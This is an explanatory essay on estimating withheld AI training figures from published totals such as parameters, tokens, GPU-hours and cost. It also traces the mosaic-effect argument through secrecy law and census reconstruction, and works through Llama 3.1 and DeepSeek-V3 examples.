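# Reconstructing AI training recipes from combined aggregate figures

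## The published figures and the equations that link them

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. During training, a cluster of specialized chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), runs batches of text through the network and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The text is split into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in a run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. In pretraining, the network learns from general text. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, then teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems.

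Developers keep most details of this process private, but some totals become public through technical reports, regulatory filings, conference slides and leaks. An aggregate figure is a single total that describes a model or its training, such as the number of parameters, the number of tokens, the cost, or the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). Equations link these totals, so an outsider who knows two or three of them can often calculate another that the developer withheld.

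The mosaic effect occurs when pieces of information that reveal little alone reveal more in combination. *Open Data Policy* (Burwell, VanRoekel and colleagues, 2013), a memorandum to US federal agencies, defined it as a risk to privacy and other interests such as security. *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), requires agencies to consider what a dataset could disclose once someone combines it with other public information. For AI models, the pieces are mostly numbers, which can be combined using algebra.

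### Scale, derived quantities and the training recipe

Knowledge about a model comes in three levels. The first is scale, the size of the model and its training run, measured in parameters, tokens and compute. The second is derived quantities, which come from dividing one total by another. The third is the training recipe, the choices someone would need to know to repeat the run: the data mixture, architecture, optimizer settings (which govern how far each step moves the parameters), schedule and post-training.

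Many current systems are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks. Such a model has two measures of scale, its total parameter count and the smaller count of active parameters used for each token. The choice of count changes the tokens-per-parameter ratio, which is training tokens divided by parameters. A model with 1 trillion total parameters, 100 billion active parameters and 34 trillion training tokens has a ratio of 34 using total parameters or 340 using active ones.

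Analysts care about this ratio because they can compare it with compute-optimal training, which splits a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens to get the lowest pretraining loss. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how poorly a model predicts held-out text before post-training. Analysts also derive utilization, the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves, as a rough measure of how good the developer's engineering is.

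These figures and equations do not determine the whole recipe. Two developers could use the same parameter count, token count and compute but different text and optimizer settings, and end up with models of quite different quality. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations across two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The policy research organization RAND calls techniques, methods and design know-how of this kind "algorithmic insights" and ranks them among the most strategically valuable assets in AI. The line between these insights and the quantities in the equations is a little blurred, since the number of active parameters is a design choice that also enters the equations.

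Developers' disclosures follow the same division. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited 41 model releases and found that 37 disclosed the size of the training data and three disclosed its composition by domain. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Of these reports, 29 gave a token count, 12 gave compute, and two described the data mixture in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it. One report gave all three. Language models classified the reports and agreed poorly with each other on the mixture question, so the figure of two is uncertain.

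The audits differ less on compute than they appear to. Islam and Zaman credited only two of the 41 releases they audited with disclosing final training compute, but they required methodological detail, and some of the reports that fell short did give GPU-hours or a compute budget. An outsider can use a GPU-hour figure for reconstruction even without that detail.

### Counting operations: C = 6ND

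The more useful of the two main equations relates compute to the size of the model and the amount of text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derive it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by only counting the operations in matrix multiplications.

A layer that receives 1,000 numbers and puts out 1,000 numbers holds a million parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. To produce an output, the chip multiplies each input by the matching parameter and adds the product to a running sum. Each parameter therefore takes one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass requires 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

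Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. For every layer, the chip calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. It uses the second result to do the same calculations for the layer before. Each of the two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token, and the two passes together take 6. Updating the parameters adds little, because developers do it once per large batch rather than once per token.

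Write N for the active parameters, D for the tokens the run processes and C for compute, and the result is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Some authors and software tools count a multiplication and its accompanying addition as one operation. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, counts them as two because chip makers' specifications do the same. Mixing the two conventions in a calculation makes the result wrong by a factor of two.

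The other convention concerns which parameters to count in N. A language model begins with an embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers by a lookup that requires no arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N. Later work on compute-optimal training included them, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) treats this as one of the differences between the two sets of results. The original 2017 Transformer shows the size of the effect in a small model. By Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count, its training took 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP over 7.5 billion tokens. Using all 210 million parameters in 6ND gives about 9.5 × 10^18, more than a third too high, while leaving out the two input embedding tables brings the estimate within a few percent of Epoch AI's count. The choice matters less in large models, where the tables hold a small share of the parameters,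 but it still matters when fitting curves to many small models. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the fitted exponent relating loss to compute varies between 0.065 and 0.074 depending only on the compute formula.

### Counting chip time: the hardware equation

The other route to C ignores the model and looks at the machines:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

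The number of chips multiplied by time is the GPU-hour total in different units, so a published GPU-hour figure can replace both factors. Peak speed is listed on the manufacturer's data sheet and depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100 peaks at about 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers (BF16) and about twice that with 8-bit numbers (FP8). Under European Commission guidelines (2025), developers may use either this equation or 6ND to estimate their own compute.

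Utilization is the troublesome factor. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and not every step can be split evenly across thousands of processors. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, puts typical utilization for large distributed runs at 30 to 50 percent. Epoch's older guide lists cases from 25 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5 percent for Google's LaMDA, as well as one training system that reportedly reached 62 percent.

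Developers also report two measures of utilization under nearly the same name. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a practical guide to compute accounting, distinguishes model utilization, which counts only the operations in 6ND, from hardware utilization, which counts every operation the chip executed. The gap comes largely from recomputation. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results in the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. If a run repeats the entire forward pass, the chip does 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, so a hardware utilization of 40 percent corresponds to a model utilization of 30 percent. Only model utilization belongs in an equation that will be combined with 6ND.

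Money offers a way in when nobody has published the GPU-hours. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, use as their simplest version

cost = price per chip-hour × chip-hours

where the price comes from cloud rental lists. At an assumed $2 an hour, a reported $28.8 million corresponds to 14.4 million GPU-hours. The catch is that "cost" has several meanings. Cottier and colleagues also calculate an amortized cost, which charges a training run only for the value the hardware loses while the run lasts (a chip keeps about 72 percent of its value after a year) plus electricity. Rental-based estimates came out about twice as high on average. The purchase price of the hardware is higher again, by one to two orders of magnitude over the amortized cost. So an outsider who divides the wrong kind of cost by a rental price can miss the GPU-hours by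 a factor of two, or by a factor of fifty.

Electricity works the same way:

energy = chip-hours × rated power per chip × average share of rated power × data-center overhead

The overhead covers cooling and power distribution. To estimate power at a given moment, rather than energy over a run, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by their rated power, by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for the building (its value for 2025). At 700 watts per chip, 10,000 H100s need nearly 14 megawatts. The same calculation can be reversed to estimate about 10,000 chips from a 14-megawatt figure in a planning document, if the chips are known to be H100s and the site does nothing else.

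### Equations and unknowns

Reconstruction uses school algebra. The two main equations contain seven quantities: compute, active parameters, tokens, chips, seconds, peak speed and utilization. Two equations can determine two unknowns, so an outsider needs values for the other five. Each published figure removes one unknown. Naming the chip and the number format removes another, because the chip's data sheet lists the peak speed. For utilization, outsiders mostly assume the typical range.

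The five figures must be independent, meaning that none can be calculated from the others. If a developer publishes compute, parameters and tokens, one of the three is redundant because it follows from the other two, and it doesn't help solve for the hardware figures. Cost and energy equations help only when they add fewer unknowns than published figures, which is why public rental prices are so useful. An outsider may also assume that the developer trained compute-optimally, which ties tokens to parameters and replaces one missing figure.

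Suppose a developer discloses that it trained a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10,000 chips for 60 days, and that each chip has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second. It doesn't disclose the training compute or the amount of data. Sixty days is 5.18 million seconds, so the run used 5.18 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or 14.4 million GPU-hours. At peak speed, the chips would have done 5.13 × 10^25 operations. At an assumed 40 percent utilization, they did 2.05 × 10^25. Dividing that by 6 and by the 100 billion parameters gives about 34 trillion training tokens.

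The assumption about utilization carries straight through:

| Assumed utilization | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.54 × 10^25 | 25.6 trillion | 256 |
| 40% | 2.05 × 10^25 | 34.2 trillion | 342 |
| 50% | 2.56 × 10^25 | 42.7 trillion | 427 |

Because the equations consist only of multiplication and division, a 25 percent error in one input produces a 25 percent error in compute, in tokens and in the ratio. When several inputs are uncertain, the least certain one contributes most of the overall uncertainty. If the 100 billion parameters were also a guess, accurate to within a factor of two, the token estimate would range from about 13 trillion to 85 trillion in the worst case, where both errors push it in the same direction. If the errors are independent, their squares add on a logarithmic scale, giving an overall uncertainty of a factor of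 about 2.1. This is barely more than the factor of two from the parameter guess alone, so knowing utilization more precisely would hardly improve the estimate.

An extra published figure lets readers check whether the others are consistent. If the developer also publishes a count of 30 trillion tokens, readers can calculate utilization instead of assuming it. 6ND gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 35 percent of the peak, an ordinary value. A count of 60 trillion would imply 70 percent, above every large-run figure in Epoch AI's guide. In that case, at least one of the figures is wrong or covers something different from the rest. The run may have used 8-bit arithmetic, whose higher peak would bring utilization back to 35 percent, or the 60 days may have left out part of the training. The mismatch alone does not show which explanation is correct.

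### Epoch AI's estimates and their grades

Epoch AI maintains the best-known collection of such estimates, and its practice has become something of a standard. When a developer reports compute directly, Epoch AI records that figure. Otherwise it uses the hardware equation or counts operations from the architecture and the data. It prefers counting whenever there is enough information, because the hardware equation usually requires an assumption about utilization.

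Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Image GPT, a 2020 OpenAI model, depends on two assumptions that a count from the architecture would not need. OpenAI had said that the model took roughly 2,500 days of work on a V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI multiplied this by a peak of 125 × 10^12 FLOP per second and a utilization of 30 percent and got 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. It assumed the utilization and inferred the number format from the date and the size of the company.

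Where both methods are possible, Epoch AI recommends using both and comparing the results. It did this for a few models, and the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7, which is reassuring, though the sample is small. In an analysis of growth rates, Epoch AI also multiplied chip speed, chip quantity and training time across leading models and found that the product grew about 4.3-fold a year, compared with 4.2-fold for recorded compute. This second agreement deserves less weight because some compute figures in the database were calculated with the hardware equation. Only 22 of the models had a utilization estimate.

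When a model has almost no published details, Epoch AI can also estimate its compute from its benchmark scores. It fits curves relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that would match the unknown model's scores. Epoch AI advises leaving these estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark performance, because the reasoning would be circular.

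Every entry has a confidence grade, which Epoch AI defines as a 90 percent interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. An estimate that lacks only the utilization figure counts as Confident, so the invented run above would qualify. MedBERT, a medical language model, has a lower grade. Its developers reported one week on one V100 but not the arithmetic precision, which alone could change the compute estimate fourfold. Speculative entries rely almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported quantities. A Speculative interval spans nearly a thousandfold from end to end. For an estimate of 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP, it would run from 6.6 × 10^23 to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The grade describes the least certain of an entry's compute, parameter and dataset values, so an entry with a reliable parameter count can still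 have a low grade because its compute figure is uncertain.

### What breaks the equations

The formula 6ND leaves out attention, the operations by which a model compares each token with the others in its context. These operations involve no parameters, and their number grows with the length of the context. In the standard architecture that Kaplan and colleagues analyze, attention adds a fraction of 6ND equal to the context length divided by twelve times the network's width. For a network 16,384 numbers wide and a context of 8,192 tokens, the addition is 4 percent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a set of counting rules from an association of large AI developers, accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent, so it would allow this omission. At a context of 131,072 tokens, attention adds 67 percent, and anyone who uses 6ND to infer the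 number of tokens from compute will overestimate it.

D is the number of tokens the run processes, including repeats, so it can be larger than the dataset. The 34 trillion tokens in the example could be 34 trillion tokens of distinct text or 8.5 trillion shown four times, and the equations can't distinguish the two. Putting a published dataset size into 6ND without multiplying by the number of passes underestimates the compute if the developer repeated the data.

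Mixed number formats complicate the hardware side of the calculation. The Frontier Model Forum recommends counting every operation equally whatever its precision, which keeps C well defined, but a chip's speed depends on the precision. If half the operations in a run use BF16 and half use FP8 on an H100, the effective peak is about 1,320 × 10^12 FLOP per second, a third above the BF16 value. A developer that says only that it trained "in FP8" has probably kept some operations in higher precision, and an outsider cannot tell how many.

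The 6ND formula fits post-training badly. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates answers, which takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and then trains on some of them, which takes 6. If the developer discards nine in ten answers and all answers are the same length, each token used in training takes 26 FLOP per active parameter rather than 6. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists other uses of compute that the usual metrics leave out: training a model to imitate a larger one, generating synthetic training data, and running reward models, which score a model's answers during training. If a compute total includes any of this work, dividing it by 6N will not give the pretraining token count.

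Failed runs and experiments raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final training run. Whether a published total includes this extra compute depends on who counted it. The Frontier Model Forum would exclude discarded versions, whereas the first principle in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) is that developers should count all of a project's costs and compute. If the 14.4 million GPU-hours in the invented example covered the whole project instead of the final run, the estimate of 34 trillion tokens would drop to between 8.5 trillion and 28 trillion.

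## The mosaic argument in state secrecy, trade secrets and the census

Courts and statisticians argued about the mosaic effect long before AI developers published token counts. Most of the arguments were about whether someone had shown, rather than merely asserted, that harmless items would reveal a secret when combined.

### State secrets and judicial deference

The best-known judicial statement of the idea is in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), where the D.C. Circuit likened modern intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous pieces. Twenty-seven people and organizations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued over the National Security Agency's interception of international messages and wanted to know whether the agency had acquired theirs. They argued that a yes or no would reveal nothing about its methods, which the court called naive. A foreign organization that had written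 to several of the plaintiffs would know which circuits had carried each exchange. If the government confirmed interception for some plaintiffs and denied it for others, the organization could compare the two groups and work out which circuits the agency monitored.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *CIA v. Sims* (1985) involved a shorter inference, from an institution to its researcher. The CIA's MKULTRA project had sponsored research on brainwashing and interrogation at 80 institutions. Requesters used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to government records, to ask who had done the work and where. The Court let the agency withhold the researchers' names as intelligence sources. It also let the agency withhold institutions' names, because someone familiar with the project could often use them to identify the researchers.

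A reader can follow and judge both of these inferences, but the courts' deference also covers inferences that a reader can't check. *Halkin* gives "utmost deference" to the executive's claims about military secrets and requires only a reasonable danger of exposure. *Sims* defers because the head of the CIA knows the whole picture and judges don't, and because explaining why an item must stay secret could itself inform a foreign intelligence service. The second reason identifies a real difficulty, since an agency that lays out the whole mosaic in open court has assembled it for the adversary. But deferring for that reason also lets an agency win without showing the inference to anyone who might contest it.

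The executive branch has a similar rule for its own documents. Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. NASA's regulations repeat both conditions in *§ 1203.302*. As written, the rule is demanding because officials must identify what the combination adds.

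Agencies also withhold totals. According to the legal news site FOIA Advisor, a federal district court in *Judicial Watch v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026) let the FBI redact the total it paid Twitter each quarter from 2016 to 2023 for handling legal requests, although the public already knew the requests existed. Anyone who knew the typical fee could have estimated the number of requests by dividing a quarterly total by that fee, much as an outsider estimates GPU-hours by dividing a training cost by a rental price.

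David Pozen, then a law student, traced the history of the mosaic argument in a 2005 note for the Yale Law Journal. He accepted that the effect is real but criticized agencies for invoking it in ways nobody could falsify, which invited overuse. An agency can say that a document would complete a mosaic without producing the other pieces, and the requester has no way to show that those pieces don't exist or don't fit. In WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, a radio interview, Pozen added that agencies are drawn to the argument when their case is otherwise weak, and that challengers had defeated it in only one FOIA case. Jaffer (2010) says in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a description of the world, but that officials usually offer it as an argument for keeping or collecting something.

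The FBI tried a test called Operation Mosaic, which its director, William Webster, described in 1982. It concerned how requesters could combine released records with each other or with what they already knew. The D.C. Circuit's *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019) recounts the test but reports no results. The court was deciding whether the FBI had adequately explained its search for its own files on the subject, and found that it had not.

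### The H-bomb article

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland and the magazine said that everything in the article was already public. The government replied in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, that much of it was not public. It also claimed the power to censor public information if combining it made it dangerous enough.

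Judge Robert Warren stopped publication, but on narrower grounds. He found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in the public literature, so the case is weaker support for a pure mosaic theory than people sometimes assume. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in assembling the material, which took enough expertise to tell relevant information from irrelevant and to ask the right questions or make the right guesses. The judge doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a bomb also takes a large industrial base, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches.

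The magazine asked the district court to lift the order that June because newspaper and magazine articles had since touched on the same ideas. Warren refused. He saw a marked difference between specifying the three concepts the government had identified as key and mentioning many that might or might not matter. If the public literature contained 20 candidate ideas and three were correct, there would be 1,140 ways to choose three, so a writer who named the right ones would convey a good deal even if every idea was already in print. According to an affidavit printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic conceptual secret was in eleven lines of the manuscript.

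The finding that the three concepts were still secret looks shakier. Officials had mistakenly declassified two government reports, at least one of which contained all three, and the reports had been on open shelves at the Los Alamos library for several years. Warren held that the mistaken declassification did not put the reports in the public domain, but conceded that he couldn't tell whether any foreign scientist had read them. The government dropped the case in September 1979 after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. *The Progressive* published the article that November, and no appeals court ruled on the theory.

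Warren's opinion also mentions a calculation that closely resembles the ones outsiders now make about AI models. The physicist G. I. Taylor worked out the energy of the first nuclear explosion from published photographs. For a strong blast in air,

energy ≈ air density × radius⁵ ÷ time²

Taylor measured the fireball's radius as about 130 meters 25 milliseconds after detonation. With air at 1.2 kilograms per cubic meter, the formula gives about 7.1 × 10^13 joules, equivalent to 17,000 tons of TNT. A reanalysis published in 2021 put the yield near 25,000 tons, so Taylor's estimate was about a third too low. That is impressive for a figure the government was keeping secret, but the yield is only a total, and knowing it would not have helped another country work out how to build the bomb.

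### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory tested the separate question of whether public knowledge was enough to design a nuclear weapon. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has compiled the government's releases on this test, known as the Nth Country Experiment. In 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with recent doctorates to design a credible nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. A third joined in 1965 and one left the next year. They could use the laboratory's computers, but they could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody would give away an answer through a facial expression.

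By the spring of 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had finished designing a plutonium implosion bomb. One of them later recalled being told that it would have produced an explosion on the order of Hiroshima's. Nobody built the bomb, so that estimate rests on the judgment of weapons experts. The exercise is still far better evidence than an affidavit, because the laboratory fixed the inputs in advance and people who knew the right answer checked the design.

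The result has limits. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, doubted that any three physicists could have done it, and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime designers had not. Making the plutonium would have required a reactor and processing plants costing an estimated $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run. The team saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without test explosions.

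Government reviewers redacted two parts of the released report that bear on the mosaic effect. One is the substance of an appendix on what the physicists knew about nuclear weapons before they started, which a reader would need to measure how much the public literature added. The other is the bibliography, although every work the team relied on was unclassified. A list of the useful works would save the next team much of the searching, just as naming the right three concepts out of 20 would.

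### Combinations as trade secrets

Trade secret law gives companies similar protection but requires more proof from them. In the United States, a trade secret must have economic value because others don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. A combination can qualify even if every part of it is public. Courts usually quote the test from *Imperial Chemical Industries v. National Distillers* (1965), a federal appeals decision, which requires that the parts work together as a unified process or design and that the particular combination give a competitive advantage.

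In *Metallurgical Industries v. Fourtek* (1986), an appeals court held that a jury could find a trade secret in a set of furnace modifications even if each one was well known. Metallurgical Industries reclaimed tungsten carbide from scrap by heating it with zinc in a vacuum furnace, a process already described in the trade literature. Its first furnace worked badly, so the company changed the heating elements, replaced one large crucible with several small ones, and added plates to cool the zinc vapor and filters to protect the pumps. Former employees of its furnace supplier then built a similar furnace for another customer. The defendants argued that the process and the individual changes were well known. The court reasoned that no one could learn from a general description of zinc recovery which modifications would make a commercial furnace work.

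A training recipe might qualify as a trade secret on the same reasoning, since developers combine many published techniques with unpublished choices about which to use and how. But a company making that claim must identify the combination to the court, under seal if necessary, and the other side's lawyers and experts can then try to show that it was obvious or already in use. An intelligence agency relying on *Sims* may never face that kind of challenge. Trade secret law also permits reverse engineering and independent discovery, so a competitor who works out a combination from published figures has not stolen it.

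### Reconstructing census records

Statisticians have the most exact version of the mosaic effect, because they can state it as a theorem and test it against real records. Take four people, Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee, each of whom either has some private trait or doesn't. An agency publishes three counts:

| Group | Number with the trait |
|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cal | 2 |
| Ana, Ben, Dee | 2 |
| Ana, Cal, Dee | 1 |

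No single count shows whether any particular person has the trait, but together the counts show it for all four. The first two groups have the same count and differ only in Cal and Dee, so those two must have the same status. If both had the trait, the third count would be at least 2, so neither does. Ana must therefore account for the 1 in the third group, and Ben must have the trait to bring the first count to 2.

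The three equations determine four unknowns only because each unknown must be 0 or 1. Even a little noise weakens the attack. If each published count could be off by one in either direction, 11 of the 16 possible combinations fit the table.

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*, worked out how much noise is enough to protect individual records. Suppose an attacker can ask how many people in any group have some trait, and every answer is within some error E of the truth. After asking about every possible group, the attacker picks any set of records that fits all the answers. Now take the group of people who have the trait but lack it in the attacker's records. The true count for that group is its full size and the attacker's count is zero. The published answer is within E of both, so the group has at most 2E people. The same limit applies to people wrongly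 recorded as having the trait, so at most 4E records are wrong in total. Asking about every group is impossible for a large database, but Dinur and Nissim also showed that a practical number of randomly chosen questions recovers nearly all the records if the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of people. For 10,000 people, that means errors well below 100.

The usefulness of such a guarantee depends on how common the trait is. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 100, the 4E bound allows up to 400 wrong records. If half the people have the trait, this is far better than guessing, which would get about 5,000 wrong. If only 100 people have it, answering "no" for everybody would get just 100 records wrong without using any statistics.

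The US Census Bureau found this problem in its own publications. Its staff used tables from the 2010 census to reconstruct a record for each of the 308.7 million people counted, giving their sex, age, race, ethnicity and census block, the smallest area for which the Bureau publishes figures. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, announced in 2019 that 46 percent of the reconstructed records matched a confidential record exactly, and 71 percent matched if age could be off by a year. When the team linked the records to commercial databases to attach names, it got 138 million apparent identifications, of which 52 million, or 17 percent of the population, were correct.

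Ruggles and Van Riper objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022) that the Bureau had no control group. A match requires only that someone on the block has the same characteristics. On a block of 200 people spread evenly over 85 ages and two sexes, a randomly chosen age and sex will fit at least one resident about 69 percent of the time. Many blocks are also fairly uniform by race and ethnicity, so assigning everyone the most common category is often right. When they simulated such guessing, about 41 percent of the records matched, not far below the Bureau's 46 percent.

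The objection was a good one, and the Bureau changed its measurement in response. *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (Abowd and colleagues, 2023) first identified blocks where only one set of records could have produced the published tables when ages were sorted into 38 groups. These made up 70 percent of blocks and held 97 million people. An attacker could tell from the tables alone that the reconstruction of these blocks was right. The paper then examined 3.4 million people in them who were unique on their block by age and sex and did not share its most common race and ethnicity, so guessing the most common category would be wrong for all of them. The reconstruction let an attacker infer their race and ethnicity with 95 percent accuracy.

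This counters the claim that the method does no better than chance, but the 46 percent is still not a reliable measure of harm, because much of it could have come from guessing. The two sides still disagree about how serious the threat was and whether it justified the noise the Bureau added to its 2020 statistics.

The dispute suggests judging any claimed reconstruction of an AI model by what quantity the outsider inferred, how close the inference came to the true value, and how much closer it came than a guess from public knowledge. Suppose someone combines published figures and infers a utilization of 38 percent when the truth is 41. The error is only 7 percent, but a guess of 40, the middle of the usual range for large runs, would have been closer. A 7 percent error in a token count would be a real gain if people had known only that the developer used between 10 trillion and 60 trillion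 tokens.

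## Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3: working out hardware utilization

The best test of the equations is a model whose developer published both the inputs and the resulting utilization. Two open-weight models come close. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 that December. Both remain useful because their developers published token counts, chip-hours and utilization, so an outsider can calculate utilization from the totals and compare it with what the developer measured.

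### Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning that every token passes through all of its parameters, so its total and active counts are the same. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The counting formula then gives

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25. The match is less impressive than it looks, because Meta may well have used the same formula.

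Meta lists the chip-hours separately, on the model card, a data sheet that accompanies the release. Training this model took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. Dividing the total training FLOP by that figure gives an average of 341 trillion FLOP per second per chip. The H100's BF16 peak is 989 trillion, so utilization was 34.5 percent.

The card's carbon emissions figures can also be used to estimate GPU-hours. Meta lists 2,040 tons for the 70-billion-parameter model, which took 7.0 million GPU-hours, and 8,930 tons for the 405B. If Meta had withheld the larger model's hours, anyone could have multiplied the smaller model's hours by the ratio of emissions and got 30.6 million, within 1 percent of the true figure. The card also lists a total of 39.3 million hours for all three models in the family. Mistakenly dividing the 405B's compute by that total gives a utilization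 of only 27 percent.

Meta reports higher utilization than 34.5 percent. Its figures are 43 percent on 8,192 chips, 41 percent on 16,384 chips, and 38 percent on 16,384 chips after it lengthened the context to 131,072 tokens. These figures cover the time the chips were training, whereas the model card's hours probably cover all the time they were allocated, including when the job was down.

During a 54-day snapshot of pretraining, Meta counted 466 interruptions, or one every 2.8 hours. The chips work in lockstep, so a single failure can stop all of them. Of the interruptions, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78 percent of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Meta still achieved more than 90 percent effective training time, so each interruption lost less than 17 minutes on average. At 90 percent effective time, 41 percent utilization while running becomes 36.9 percent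 overall. The snapshot covers only part of the run, since 30.84 million chip-hours would take 78 days even with 16,384 chips throughout, and effective training time may have been higher or lower in the other weeks.

Attention probably explains much of the remaining gap between 36.9 and 34.5 percent. The 6ND formula leaves it out, but Meta seems to have counted it. Attention adds up to 67 percent to the work at the longest context, so if the 38 percent figure excluded it, the chips would have been running at as much as 63 percent of peak, far faster than on short contexts. In a benchmark for the same model, Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9 percent more than 6ND. Using that count raises the outsider's estimate to 37.6 percent. With effective training time of about 92 percent, that becomes 41 percent while the chips were running.

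Part of the gap may also arise because the GPU-hours cover more training than the outsider's compute figure does. Meta describes long-context training on about 800 billion tokens as a stage after the 15.6 trillion. If the GPU-hours include that stage, the compute figure is at least 5 percent too low. We can't tell from the published numbers how much each cause contributes, but together the causes are easily large enough to close the gap.

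### DeepSeek-V3 and the choice of peak

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. As SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* notes, it has the same computing power but slower connections between chips. With active parameters, the formula gives

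6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing the training compute by 9.59 × 10^9 chip-seconds gives 343 trillion FLOP per second for each chip. Using total parameters by mistake would give about 6,200 trillion, more than three times the chip's FP8 peak, so an outsider would notice the error at once.

The 343 trillion operations per second is 35 percent of the BF16 peak and 17 percent of the FP8 peak. Neither peak is quite the right denominator, because DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications in FP8 but kept attention, the embeddings, the output layer and the routing between experts in higher precision.

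Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gave a third estimate, about 23 percent, using the FP8 peak but assuming that DeepSeek had the slower PCIe version of the H800, which peaks at about 1,500 trillion FLOP per second. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* assumed the faster SXM version. DeepSeek's hardware paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), describes the chips as SXM, which rules out the 23 percent estimate. The parameters, tokens and hours could not rule it out, because they were the same for all three estimates of 17, 23 and 35 percent.

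The paper also gives two measured utilization figures, 38.94 and 43.73 percent, both relative to the BF16 peak. A language model compares each token only with earlier ones, so half of the grid of token pairs goes unused. The lower figure includes only the used half, and the higher figure includes the whole grid.

The gap between the outsider's 35 percent and DeepSeek's 39 percent comes entirely from attention. Zhao and colleagues report that the 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or 1,542 tokens per second on each chip. At 6 × 37 billion = 222 billion FLOP per token, each chip performed 342 trillion FLOP per second, almost exactly the outsider's result. With attention included, at a context of 4,096 tokens, they count about 250 billion FLOP per token, which gives 385 trillion FLOP per second and 39 percent. Attention adds about 13 percent, compared with 5 percent under the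 standard formula for a dense network of the same width, because a mixture-of-experts model uses few of its parameters for each token, which makes attention a larger share of the computation.

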